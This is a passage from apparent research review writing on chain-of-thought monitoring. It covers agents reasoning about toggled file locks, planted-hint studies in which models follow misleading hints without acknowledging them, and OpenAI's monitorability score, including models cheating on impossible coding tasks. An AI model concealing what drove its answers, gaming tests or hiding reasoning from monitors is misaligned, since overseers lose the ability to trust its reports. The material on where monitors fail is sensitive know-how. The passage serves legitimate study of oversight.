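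A harder problem is that if a task is difficult enough for the model to follow a wrong step, a weaker monitor may not recognise the mistake either. This matters less for deliberate misbehaviour, because a monitor can recognise a plan to cheat on a test even if it couldn't pass the test.

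## Locked files: reasoning about a state that keeps changing

Most of the experiments so far asked a model a question and looked at its answer. An agent, a model that issues commands and sees their results, makes a series of decisions while its surroundings change, so a conclusion it wrote down earlier may no longer be true. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested whether such an agent's written reasoning helps with the current decision or serves as notes for later ones.

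### An episode with four files

The agent manages alpha.log, beta.log, gamma.log and report.txt. Each file is in /logs or already in /archive, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has eight turns, with one command per turn, to move every unlocked log file into /archive. It must never touch a locked file, and report.txt must be locked at the end.

At the start, the agent sees which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The agent learns which file changed but not whether it is now locked. It can work this out from the history, or use a turn to run a command that checks the lock.

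In one episode, Qwen3-8B played without reasoning. At the start, alpha.log was unlocked and the other three files were locked. The agent went to /logs and listed its contents, beta.log and gamma.log. The system then announced a toggle on gamma.log, which unlocked it because it had started locked, but the agent still checked the file before moving it. The next toggle unlocked beta.log, and the agent again checked the file and moved it. The last toggle locked beta.log, and the agent checked it once more, although it was already in the archive. The agent then ended the episode without breaking a rule.

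The agent could have worked out the results of all three checks from the history. Qwen3-8B averaged about three lock checks per episode without reasoning and about half as many with it.

### Writing reasoning now, or keeping it for later

Mouseli and Moayedi switched reasoning on and off in the same model, and separately varied how much of its earlier text stayed in the prompt. The record of commands and results always stayed, so the agent never lacked the information it needed. When the agent tried to move or delete a file in /logs, the file was locked in the following share of attempts:

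| | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasoning each turn, only past commands kept | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Reasoning each turn, past replies also kept | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning each turn, all past reasoning kept | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

The replies in the third row are what the model writes after its trace, often a sentence or two about the files followed by the command. Mouseli and Moayedi call them "notes."

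Writing a trace at each turn lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 20.9 percentage points, even when each trace disappeared from the prompt before the next turn. Keeping the old traces lowered the rate by another 0.5 points, which could be chance. The agent completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so it wasn't just avoiding risk.

Old traces mattered more in episodes with sixteen turns and seven toggles, where keeping them lowered the rate by 2.8 points. They also seem to have made some new reasoning unnecessary. In the shorter episodes, Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn without its old traces and about 3,600 with them.

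Old traces also helped agents that didn't reason. Mouseli and Moayedi selected decision points from the middle of saved episodes and made the model choose a command immediately. Keeping the earlier traces cut violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B, and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the reason is that the agents attempted less. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves with old traces and no new reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned without old traces.

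These results show that reasoning mattered, but they don't show that the changing locks were the reason. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose a locked log file 112 times. In 106 of these cases, the file's last stated value was "locked" and no toggle had affected it since, so the agent only had to read the value and obey the rule. None of the agents broke the rule before the first toggle, so toggles may make agents worse at using facts that haven't changed, but Mouseli and Moayedi didn't test this.

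### A note that goes out of date

A second experiment isolates the effect of a change. For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi found 150 points at which the agent's latest note about a file's lock was correct. They then continued each history in two ways, with and without a newly announced toggle of that file. In half the cases the note said the file was unlocked, so the toggle locked it and made moving it a violation. With its notes still in the prompt, Qwen3-8B moved the file this often:

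| | No toggle | After a toggle |
|---|---|---|
| Note says unlocked, no reasoning | 36 of 75 | 31 of 75 |
| Note says unlocked, with reasoning | 52 of 75 | 21 of 75 |
| Note says locked, no reasoning | 3 of 75 | 9 of 75 |
| Note says locked, with reasoning | 0 of 75 | 19 of 75 |

Without reasoning, the agent hardly responded to the toggle and made 31 unsafe moves. It made only 10 when the notes were missing, so the outdated notes led to more unsafe moves. Notes did not have this effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which made 17 unsafe moves with them and 20 without.

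Mouseli and Moayedi measure the response by how far the share of moves shifts in the right direction. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's shifts were (36 − 31)/75 = 0.07 and (9 − 3)/75 = 0.08, an average of 0.07. With reasoning, they were 0.41 and 0.25, an average of 0.33. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average rose from 0.11 without reasoning to 0.31 with it.

With reasoning, Qwen3-8B still made 21 unsafe moves. In every case, the same file had been toggled earlier, and the model wrongly concluded in its trace that the file was unlocked. In eleven of the traces, it even wrote that the lock had toggled "again". Mouseli and Moayedi then labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence, and in a rerun the unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13. Without reasoning, the labels made no clear difference, as one would expect if the model was using its trace to count the toggles.

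Agents with long-term memories have a similar problem. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which new evidence invalidates a stored fact about a user. Models often accepted questions that assumed the old fact was still true. They also had trouble recognising that one change in a user's circumstances could invalidate other memories.

### When old reasoning is worth keeping

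Other studies found different effects from keeping an agent's earlier traces. MiniMax (2025) reported that keeping them raised its M2 model's score from 64 to 87 on Tau², a test of customer-service agents, and from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, a test of web search. On a set of software repairs, the score rose only from 67.2 to 69.4. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found gains of about 3% to 5% for two small Qwen3 models that had to call tools over several turns. But in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), keeping earlier reasoning lowered the average score on three of four conversation tasks.

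*Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing an agent's old traces in two environments. On HotpotQA, where an agent combines facts from several texts to answer a question, removing them lowered four models' scores by 9 to 23 percentage points. In ScienceWorld, a simulated world in which agents carry out school science tasks, removing them made no clear difference to four Qwen3 models' success. A fifth model, gpt-oss-20b, solved 20 of 88 tasks without its old traces and 3 with them.

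One explanation is that facts in a text stay true while the agent works on the question, whereas a simulated world changes with every action. Old reasoning would then stay useful on HotpotQA but not in ScienceWorld. This explanation is inferred from two environments that differ in many other ways, and it doesn't fit well with MiniMax's large gain on Tau², where customers' records can also change during a conversation.

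Old traces also contain plans and reasons, which may stay useful longer than descriptions of the current state. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug from spring 2026 that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn in some coding sessions. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its previous choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. In the file system, Qwen3.5-9B was more likely to finish with report.txt locked when its old traces stayed in the prompt. When it had to act without reasoning, notes about what to do prevented more violations than notes that only gave a lock's state.

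The agent may not need its earlier reasoning if the result is available elsewhere. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that old reasoning becomes easier to replace once the agent has recorded its conclusions in code or files, or once they appear in tool output. For example, a coding agent that has fixed a bug can read the new code without rereading how it found the fix.

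### Knowing the state is not enough

To check whether the content of the trace mattered, Mouseli and Moayedi replaced it with other text. They took 400 saved prompts for each model and varied what came just before the command. The table shows how many attempts to move or delete a file in /logs involved a locked one:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
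| As many dots as the trace had tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| A trace written for a different history | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| An accurate table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own trace | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

There were few attempts, but the model's own trace worked far better than anything else. Filler had no effect here, although it had helped some larger models with competition mathematics.

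The result for the table of locks is surprising because the table gave the model the answer it supposedly needed to work out. Qwen3-8B checked a lock 18 times instead of 155 and made more moves, often moving a file that the table had just listed as locked. It therefore made more violations in total than with no added text, although a smaller share of its attempts were unsafe.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw something similar when gpt-oss-20b had to navigate a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still chose to walk into it. They also tracked which move the model preferred as it wrote its trace. Of 682 changes in preference, only 14 came with a change in whether the model's reports about the grid were correct.

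These small agents therefore seem to use the trace both to work out the current state and to connect that state to the rule and the next command. The second use would explain why reasoning prevented so many violations involving files whose locks had never changed.

### Following a trace that is wrong

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether the agent acts on its trace or on the history. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started locked, let the model write a trace for each version, and then swapped the traces.

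With its own traces, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when the file was unlocked and in none when it was locked. When the file was locked but the trace came from the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B made the same mistake in 41 of 104 pairs. Changing the history while keeping the trace the same altered the decision in at most two pairs, so the agents' decisions depended almost entirely on the trace.

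In a harder version, the file's lock toggled once after the start. The model now had to combine two pieces of information, and the starting value alone pointed the wrong way. Qwen3-8B moved the file in this many of 122 pairs:

| | File now locked | File now unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 17 | 4 |
| Its own trace | 4 | 37 |
| The trace for the other version | 39 | 4 |

Without a trace, the agent tended to act on the outdated value. Its own trace mostly corrected this, and a swapped trace reversed the correction. Qwen3.5-9B didn't show this pattern. Its own trace cut unsafe moves from 98 of 303 pairs to 7 but didn't produce more correct moves, and swapping traces changed little. The evidence that actions follow the trace after a toggle therefore comes from one model.

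The agents seem to follow a trace's plan more than its individual statements. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about whether the file was locked, the decision to move it changed in just one pair. One edited trace listed alpha.log as unlocked but still concluded that the agent shouldn't touch it, and the agent left the file alone. So an agent can ignore an edit to a single step, much as Gemma did on school mathematics, and still depend on the trace as a whole.

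Okcu and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-20b one position in the grid with part of a reasoning trace from another position. On average, the model assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that belonged with the borrowed trace, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made in the position it was given. The model's preferred move usually settled about halfway through a trace. But when they added a sentence in favour of its second choice, the model switched to that move in 62.5% of cases, even when it had given its original move a probability of at least 95%. An answer that can be predicted early can therefore still depend on later text.

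The model in this experiment saw the whole grid before every move, so it didn't need to keep track of history. A model's actions can evidently follow its reasoning trace even when the task doesn't require remembering changes.

A monitor could use such a trace to predict what the agent will do, even if the trace is wrong, but it may not recognise that the action is unsafe. If the agent wrongly concludes in its trace that beta.log is unlocked, moving the file looks harmless unless the monitor checks that claim against the record of events. In the file system, a short program can easily do this by replaying the events and recovering every lock exactly. Most real tasks have no such program, and Mouseli and Moayedi didn't test a monitor.

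### Why a stored answer stops working

Rickard's students could safely memorise that 4 # 17 is 31, because the answer never changes. Whether beta.log is locked can change every few turns, so remembering the last answer isn't enough.

Mouseli and Moayedi tested this directly. When no toggle had followed the last stated value, Qwen3-8B's answers without reasoning were nearly perfect, with an AUC of 0.99. After an odd number of toggles, which reverses the value, the AUC fell to 0.28. This is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the model tended to repeat the outdated value. With its own trace, the AUC rose to 0.77. This is the clearest sign in the experiment of a switch from retrieval to computation. Qwen3.5-9B again differed, scoring 0.56 after an odd number of toggles both with and without a trace.

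Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for an explanation inside the models. The models read about objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions such as putting a watch into one box and removing a jar from another, and then had to list the contents of a particular box without reasoning in writing. If the models were updating a record of all the boxes as they read, probes should have found it. A probe could tell with almost 90% accuracy whether an object mentioned in the text was in the box the question asked about, but probes for the location of each object, regardless of the box asked about, were right less than 30% of the time.

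Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant mentions from the text all at once when the question comes, rather than keeping track of the boxes. To handle a removal, the models mark the object with a signal that suppresses its name everywhere, which leads to errors. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) also distinguishes looking up a value from maintaining a state. Maintaining a state requires one update after another, which uses up the layers of a forward pass.

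Gathering mentions works reasonably well when each instruction states its result, as "put the watch into Box 1" does. It should work badly for toggles, because the text doesn't state the new value. If so, the important property of a task is how many changes have happened since the text last stated the value, not how often things change. This is an inference that neither study tested directly.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues measured how many updates to a running total models can manage. They gave each model a list of words with numbers attached, then named some of the words and asked for the total of their numbers. Each step consisted of looking up one number and adding it to the total. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably handle more than about six steps at once. With written reasoning,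 DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that written reasoning helped older models follow a series of updates.

Sinha and colleagues also spread the additions over many turns, so that each new total built on the last. When they put wrong totals into the history, models that answered directly made more mistakes later on, and larger models were just as susceptible. Qwen3 models that wrote a trace were unaffected. Their traces didn't refer back to the earlier totals, so the models apparently worked out each answer afresh. An old total, like an old note about a lock, helps only if it is correct and the model accounts for everything that has happened since.

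None of this shows that tracking a changing state always requires writing. Sinha and colleagues point out that a sum can be split up and computed in parallel. Toggles are simpler, because the model only needs to know whether their number is odd or even. Qwen3-8B probably needed its trace because it hadn't learned to do this in a forward pass, not because the pass was too short. Astra could probably handle three toggles without a trace, given the long chains it followed in MBaert's tests. Forecasting would therefore require comparing the number of unreported changes with the number that the particular model can follow without a trace.

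## Misleading hints: does needing the reasoning make it more candid?

When Mouseli and Moayedi's agents wrongly concluded that a file was unlocked, anyone reading the trace could find the mistake. Monitoring is harder when the trace reads well but omits whatever decided the answer. To find such traces, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the model mentions it.

### Planting a hint

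In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as a suggested answer could change models' answers, although the models' written reasoning never mentioned the cues. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to reasoning models in 2025. They asked a multiple-choice question without a hint, then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switched to A, presumably because of the hint, another model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

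More recent figures are higher. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Five kinds of written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. It also depended on the hint and on how Young scored the traces:

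| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

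Both columns describe the same traces, but the keyword method counted any mention of the professor, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Redwood Research had a similar problem in 2026 when it tried to reproduce the original result for DeepSeek-R1. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, R1 appeared to disclose hints far more often than Chen and colleagues had reported. With the older Claude 3 Opus judging the same transcripts, the rate was close to theirs. Disclosure rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and some of the apparent improvement since 2025 may come from differences between judges.

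Anthropic had written in several system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that these tests no longer worked because recent models seldom followed the hints. Redwood Research found that all thirty models it tested still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often and rarely mentioned them. However, OpenAI releases only a summary of these models' reasoning, which could have left out mentions of hints in the full reasoning.

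A model that doesn't mention a hint might also have done so with more room to reason. Zaman and Srivastava found that models given a larger reasoning budget mentioned hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. But even models that write a lot sometimes fail to mention a hint that influenced them. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young found that in 11.8% of 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, neither the trace nor the final answer acknowledged it.

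### Copying a hint or working it out

Most of these hints state the answer outright, so a model can use them in a single forward pass. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that Gemini models often followed such hints without disclosing it, but rarely did so when they first had to work out what the hint meant.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. One of the complex hints numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder after dividing by 4 is 2, and the hint points to option C.

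Dhoot gave each model 60 questions from GPQA that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without a hint. This filter matters because a model that doesn't know the answer may choose the hinted option by chance. The filter roughly halved the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints.

Dhoot then measured how often a model followed a hint without disclosing it, and subtracted how often the model chose the same option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it never exceeded 5 points. The contrast that Emmons and colleagues found in Gemini therefore holds for other model families, although its size varies widely.

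The figure for complex hints may be low because models disclosed the hints or because they did not follow them. Dhoot notes that the models may have been unable to decode the hints, but this seems unlikely to be the main reason, because in a further experiment nearly every model could decode nearly every hint when it was free to write. More likely, the models could usually answer the questions without the hints, so they had little need to decode them.

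Dhoot's judge also applied different standards to the two kinds of hint. For a simple hint, the trace had to attribute the answer to the hint, but for a complex one it only had to contain the decoding, such as the numbers for X and D and the division by 4. A trace could meet the second standard without acknowledging that anyone had supplied the answer.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) separates these two standards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models clues to mathematics problems they had failed in all ten attempts. If a model then solved a problem, it had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to small puzzles. In one, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta, and the answer to the mathematics problem is the brainteaser's solution plus 4.

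Among 21,272 traces in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing, METR found only three that plausibly hid both the working and the clue. But the models did not reliably acknowledge using a clue, even when it was complex. METR illustrates the difference with an invented trace for the clue "7 + 8 * 2", in which the model claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and later adds 7 to get 23. A reader can follow every step of the calculation but gets a false account of where it came from.

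METR had to use an unusual prompt to get these results because, without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that the prompt may also have made models more likely to mention the clues.

A reader can sometimes detect a clue's influence even when the trace doesn't acknowledge it. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the final output, but not the clue. o3 recognised 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it hadn't. It did almost as well when the clue was trivial. o3 may have done so well because the problems were so hard, since a model that can't solve a problem will also struggle to write a convincing solution. On an easy question, a model could justify a hinted answer much more plausibly.

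Whether a hint needs written working depends on the model. Dhoot tested five kinds of hint at three levels of difficulty, comparing how often models could decode them with and without a trace. Most models needed a trace to find the remainder when a large product such as 4,657 × 3,286 is divided by 4, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Shorter numbers were no easier, perhaps because the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number.

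Dhoot found little or no relationship between a model's ability to decode a hint silently and how often it concealed the hint. If models wrote out their decoding only when they had to, they would have concealed more of the hints they could decode silently. The concealment rate stayed below 30% for every combination of model and hint, so even when the models didn't need to write out the working, they usually did so out of propensity.

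### When the question itself needs working

Dhoot and METR varied how much work it took to understand the hint. A five-week student project from July 2026 instead varied how much work it took to answer the question. The student gave three small models GSM8K problems, which require carrying results from one step to the next, and multiple-choice recall questions. The recall questions came from the non-mathematical subjects in MMLU and from CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge. In each hint, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it.

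| Model | GSM8K answers changed | Recall answers changed | Changed recall answers with the hint mentioned in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | 53 of 1,200 (4.4%) | 27 of 53 (51%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 11 of 500 (2.2%) | 210 of 1,200 (17.5%) | 108 of 210 (51%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0 of 500 (0%) | 489 of 1,200 (40.8%) | 1 of 489 (0.2%) |

In all three models, the hints hardly ever changed an answer in mathematics but changed many more on recall questions. Gemma followed the most hints, and its traces mentioned almost none of them. Those traces were much shorter than the other models', with a median of 147 words, but still long enough to mention the user's suggestion. A weaker judge found mentions in 7% to 18% of Gemma's traces, but the student read 50 of those traces and found none. A model that follows more hints doesn't always mention them less often, however.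 The DeepSeek model changed its recall answers four times as often as Qwen, and its traces mentioned the hint at the same rate.

The student wanted to know whether models are more open about a hint when they need their reasoning. The experiment couldn't show this because it could measure disclosure only where the hint changed the answer, which happened just 13 times in mathematics. Qwen mentioned the hint in both of its cases and the DeepSeek model in two of its eleven. The DeepSeek model's rate was lower than its 51% on recall questions, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. At the rate Qwen changed its answers, collecting 50 changed answers would take about 12,500 problems, more than GSM8K contains.

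Bürger and colleagues had a related problem with hinted MMLU questions. A model can give the hinted answer without a reasoning trace, so they found no cases where it needed the trace to give that answer.

One of the DeepSeek model's eleven cases shows why the missing measurement matters. The model did the arithmetic correctly, found a contradiction, attributed it to an error in the problem, and then gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. A reader of this trace would see careful work and a strange conclusion, but not the reason for that conclusion.

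### Can the model check the hint?

As the student points out, the models could also check the hints in mathematics, and this, rather than needing the reasoning, may have protected their answers. If a user suggests 342 and the model's own working gives 318, the model can detect the mismatch. When the hint is a letter on a recall question, the model has nothing to calculate and can only try to recall the answer again. If it remembers the fact poorly, another person's opinion may be reasonable evidence.

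An unsupported opinion can strongly influence a model's answer when the model doesn't reason in writing. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, in English and four Indian languages. When told that a subject expert had chosen a particular wrong option, the models switched to it on 41.1% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. When told that most people had chosen it, they switched on 12.5%.

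For some models, the effect of a hint also depended on how reliable its source was said to be. Gemma-4-31B switched from a correct answer to the hinted one in 1.3% of cases when the source was described as right 20% of the time, and in 58.6% when it was described as right 90% of the time. Qwen3-32B switched in about a quarter of cases under both descriptions. Following a hint can therefore be a sensible use of evidence or plain suggestibility, and a change of answer alone doesn't show which.

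To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to vary the need for a trace independently of the chance to check the hint. One missing case is simple multiplication. A model needs no trace for 7 × 8, but it would presumably still answer 56 if a user suggested 54. If so, being able to check the hint is enough to keep the answer correct. The opposite case is a question that takes a lot of written reasoning but can't be settled by calculation, such as a diagnosis from many weak signs.

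GPQA and MMLU allow a rough version of this comparison. GPQA questions generally take more reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's answers to them became readable later in the trace. Yet wrong hints succeeded more often on GPQA for almost all of Redwood Research's thirty models, so needing the trace does not seem to be enough to protect an answer. Redwood suggests that models are less committed to their own answers on harder questions. Protection therefore also seems to depend on whether the model can work out the answer reliably. This is an inference, because the two sets differ in other ways too.

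### A false hint and a false step

The student's GSM8K result seems at first to conflict with Jia and Mu's edited-step experiment, in which Gemma-2-9B bypassed 94.5% of the altered steps on the same dataset. The student chose GSM8K as a task on which models need their reasoning, and concluded that this need kept the hints from working. Jia and Mu concluded from the bypassed steps that the written reasoning did little to determine the answer.

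Recomputing would explain both results. A model that can go back to the question and redo an altered step can also redo the calculation when a user suggests a wrong total, so the false number never enters its work. This is an inference, since the two results come from different models and methods, but it assumes only that a model can solve an easy problem a second time.

On this account, a low rate of following misleading hints does not prove that a model needs its written reasoning, because a model that can do the calculation within its layers would also rarely follow them.

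If this explanation is right, a model should give in to both altered steps and misleading hints when it can't reliably redo the work. Altered steps did mislead Gemma far more often on multistep arithmetic than on GSM8K. Misleading hints should also succeed more often on the harder arithmetic. Testing this would also produce enough changed answers to measure disclosure on problems that need a trace.

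### Influence without a step of its own

Bürger and colleagues' diagnosis experiment measured whether a model disclosed what influenced its answer when the task required written reasoning. The experiment used facts that belong in the question, such as the patient's sex, rather than false hints. Recomputing the answer doesn't protect against such a fact, because the model uses it in the computation.

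They calculated the minimum share of correct answers that depended on a fact from the rate of correct answers with it, *p*₁, and without it, *p*₀:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

For example, if a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. Qwen3-8B's figure of 19% for the patient's sex comes from this formula. For an entry in the record labelled "query on thyroxine", the figure was 24%, and the model's traces almost never gave that entry as a reason either. The judge didn't count a trace as giving the fact as a reason if it only repeated the fact while summarising the case, since models often copy out the whole record before reasoning.

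Bürger and colleagues then tested whether the model had taken such a fact into account only in a single forward pass at the end. They took traces that the model had written without the fact and found the point at which its answer had settled. They then inserted the fact into the question, left the trace unchanged, and made the model answer immediately. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come earlier, while the model was writing, and reached the answer through the trace without being stated there.

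*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can bias the choices a model makes along the way while the trace still reads plausibly. A patient's sex might make one laboratory value seem slightly more alarming and another slightly less, without the trace ever discussing it. Decoding (X + D) mod 4, by contrast, takes several consecutive steps that serve no other purpose, and a reader can see them if the model writes them out.

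This difference can reconcile the diagnosis results with those of Emmons, Dhoot and METR. In their experiments, the model needed its trace to use the hint. In the diagnosis experiment, it needed its trace to reach an answer, but the fact affected that reasoning without requiring a separate calculation. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave reasons for choosing a pair of stockings but didn't mention where it lay on the table.

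The evidence comes from harmless tasks and from models with at most 31 billion parameters. Larger models might be more candid, but not necessarily because they depend more on the trace. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) attribute most of the monitorability gains they saw during training to other causes.

Needing to reason in writing may therefore protect a model's answer without making its trace candid. In school mathematics, recomputing seems to protect the answer by keeping a false number out of it. In the diagnosis task, the model also had to work through the case in writing, but its trace left out a fact that had helped decide the answer.

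## Forecasting from the task how far monitoring can be trusted

Knowing that a model needs its trace isn't enough to forecast how well a monitor will do, because a patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without the trace mentioning that influence. Bürger and colleagues write that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a monitor will catch a given misbehaviour. A forecast based on both the task and the behaviour might do better. Testing such a forecast requires a measure of how well monitoring works, and several later studies use the one OpenAI published in December 2025.

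### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues built 13 evaluations of three kinds. In each, a monitor has to infer something about the model's behaviour from what the model wrote, and the researchers have grounds for knowing the right answer.

- **Intervention tests** change the prompt and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. In one, the model diagnoses a patient with or without a section of the medical record.
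- **Process tests** use problems with only a few known solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres in an average lifetime. Experts listed three ways to solve it, such as using the Lorentz factor. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of them in the trace.
- **Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that the researchers can check directly. If a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of this.

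The score is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 dishonest runs and 5 of 100 honest ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flagging everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves, so it can fairly compare a model that cheats constantly with one that rarely does.

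Intervention tests need a correction, because a model given a hint might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Guan and colleagues imagine a model that guesses among four options and so picks the hinted one 25% of the time without the hint. With the hint, it picks that option 85% of the time. By the formula that Bürger and colleagues also use, the hint accounts for at least (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 71% of those answers. Suppose the monitor flags 60% of them. Its corrected detection rate is 0.60 / 0.71, or about 0.85. If it also correctly leaves alone 90% of the other answers given with the hint and 98% of the answers given without it, the score is

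0.85 × √(0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.80

The correction is lenient. In this example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint causes 94% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flagged only 71% of the hinted answers would get a perfect detection score while missing at least a quarter of those the hint caused.

### Longer traces, larger models and more training

Monitors generally did better when a model wrote more. The scores of OpenAI's models tended to rise with the reasoning-effort setting.

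OpenAI also trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times the pretraining compute of the smallest, and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length was usually easier to monitor than a larger model that reasoned briefly. This fits the retrieval hypothesis, since a larger model does more computation per token and so needs less written reasoning. OpenAI calls the disadvantage of choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax". The evidence is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't follow the trend.

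Reinforcement learning did little lasting harm to monitorability in the two large training runs that Guan and colleagues examined. Monitorability rose early in both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a marked drop midway through the run for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning traces. On two simple tests with hints, o3 became harder to monitor as training went on, probably because it wrote less about those questions.

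Length is a less reliable guide when the models differ in design. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied the OpenAI tests to a version of Gemma that composes text in blocks instead of one token at a time. This version wrote less than the ordinary Gemma on every test, yet monitors did about equally well with both.

The effect of extra hidden computation also varies by task. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied how many times a small model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, ran its layers for each token. Going from four loops to eight raised its score from 57% to 71% on a health task but lowered it from 61% to 54% on an engineering task. When the model had instructions to hide its reasoning, more loops lowered its scores in logic, science and engineering but changed them little on five other tasks.

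### Why harder tests scored lower

Xiong and colleagues present the most direct challenge to a forecast based on difficulty. They planted hints in questions for two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and used the same kind of score. Scores fell as the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, which come in three sizes, got bigger, and were lower on GPQA than on the easier science questions in MMLU.

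Xiong and colleagues measured disclosure, while Jia and Mu measured constraint, so this result need not contradict Jia and Mu's finding that altered steps misled Gemma more often on harder tasks. A large puzzle takes many steps to solve, but a model can copy a hinted answer without any of them, whatever the puzzle's size.

Both results may come from the same weakness, since a model that can't reliably redo the work is likely to accept both false steps and false hints. A monitor can read the false step but can't see the hint's influence unless the model writes about it. Xiong and colleagues similarly suggest that models derive their answers in writing on easy tasks, while on hard ones they may rely on the hint without showing how.

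The two findings are therefore compatible, but together they rule out forecasting better monitoring just because a task is harder. They also show why OpenAI's result on trace length doesn't transfer from one task to another. Raising the effort setting lets a model reason longer about the same question, while a harder question both lengthens the trace and changes how well the model can do without the hint.

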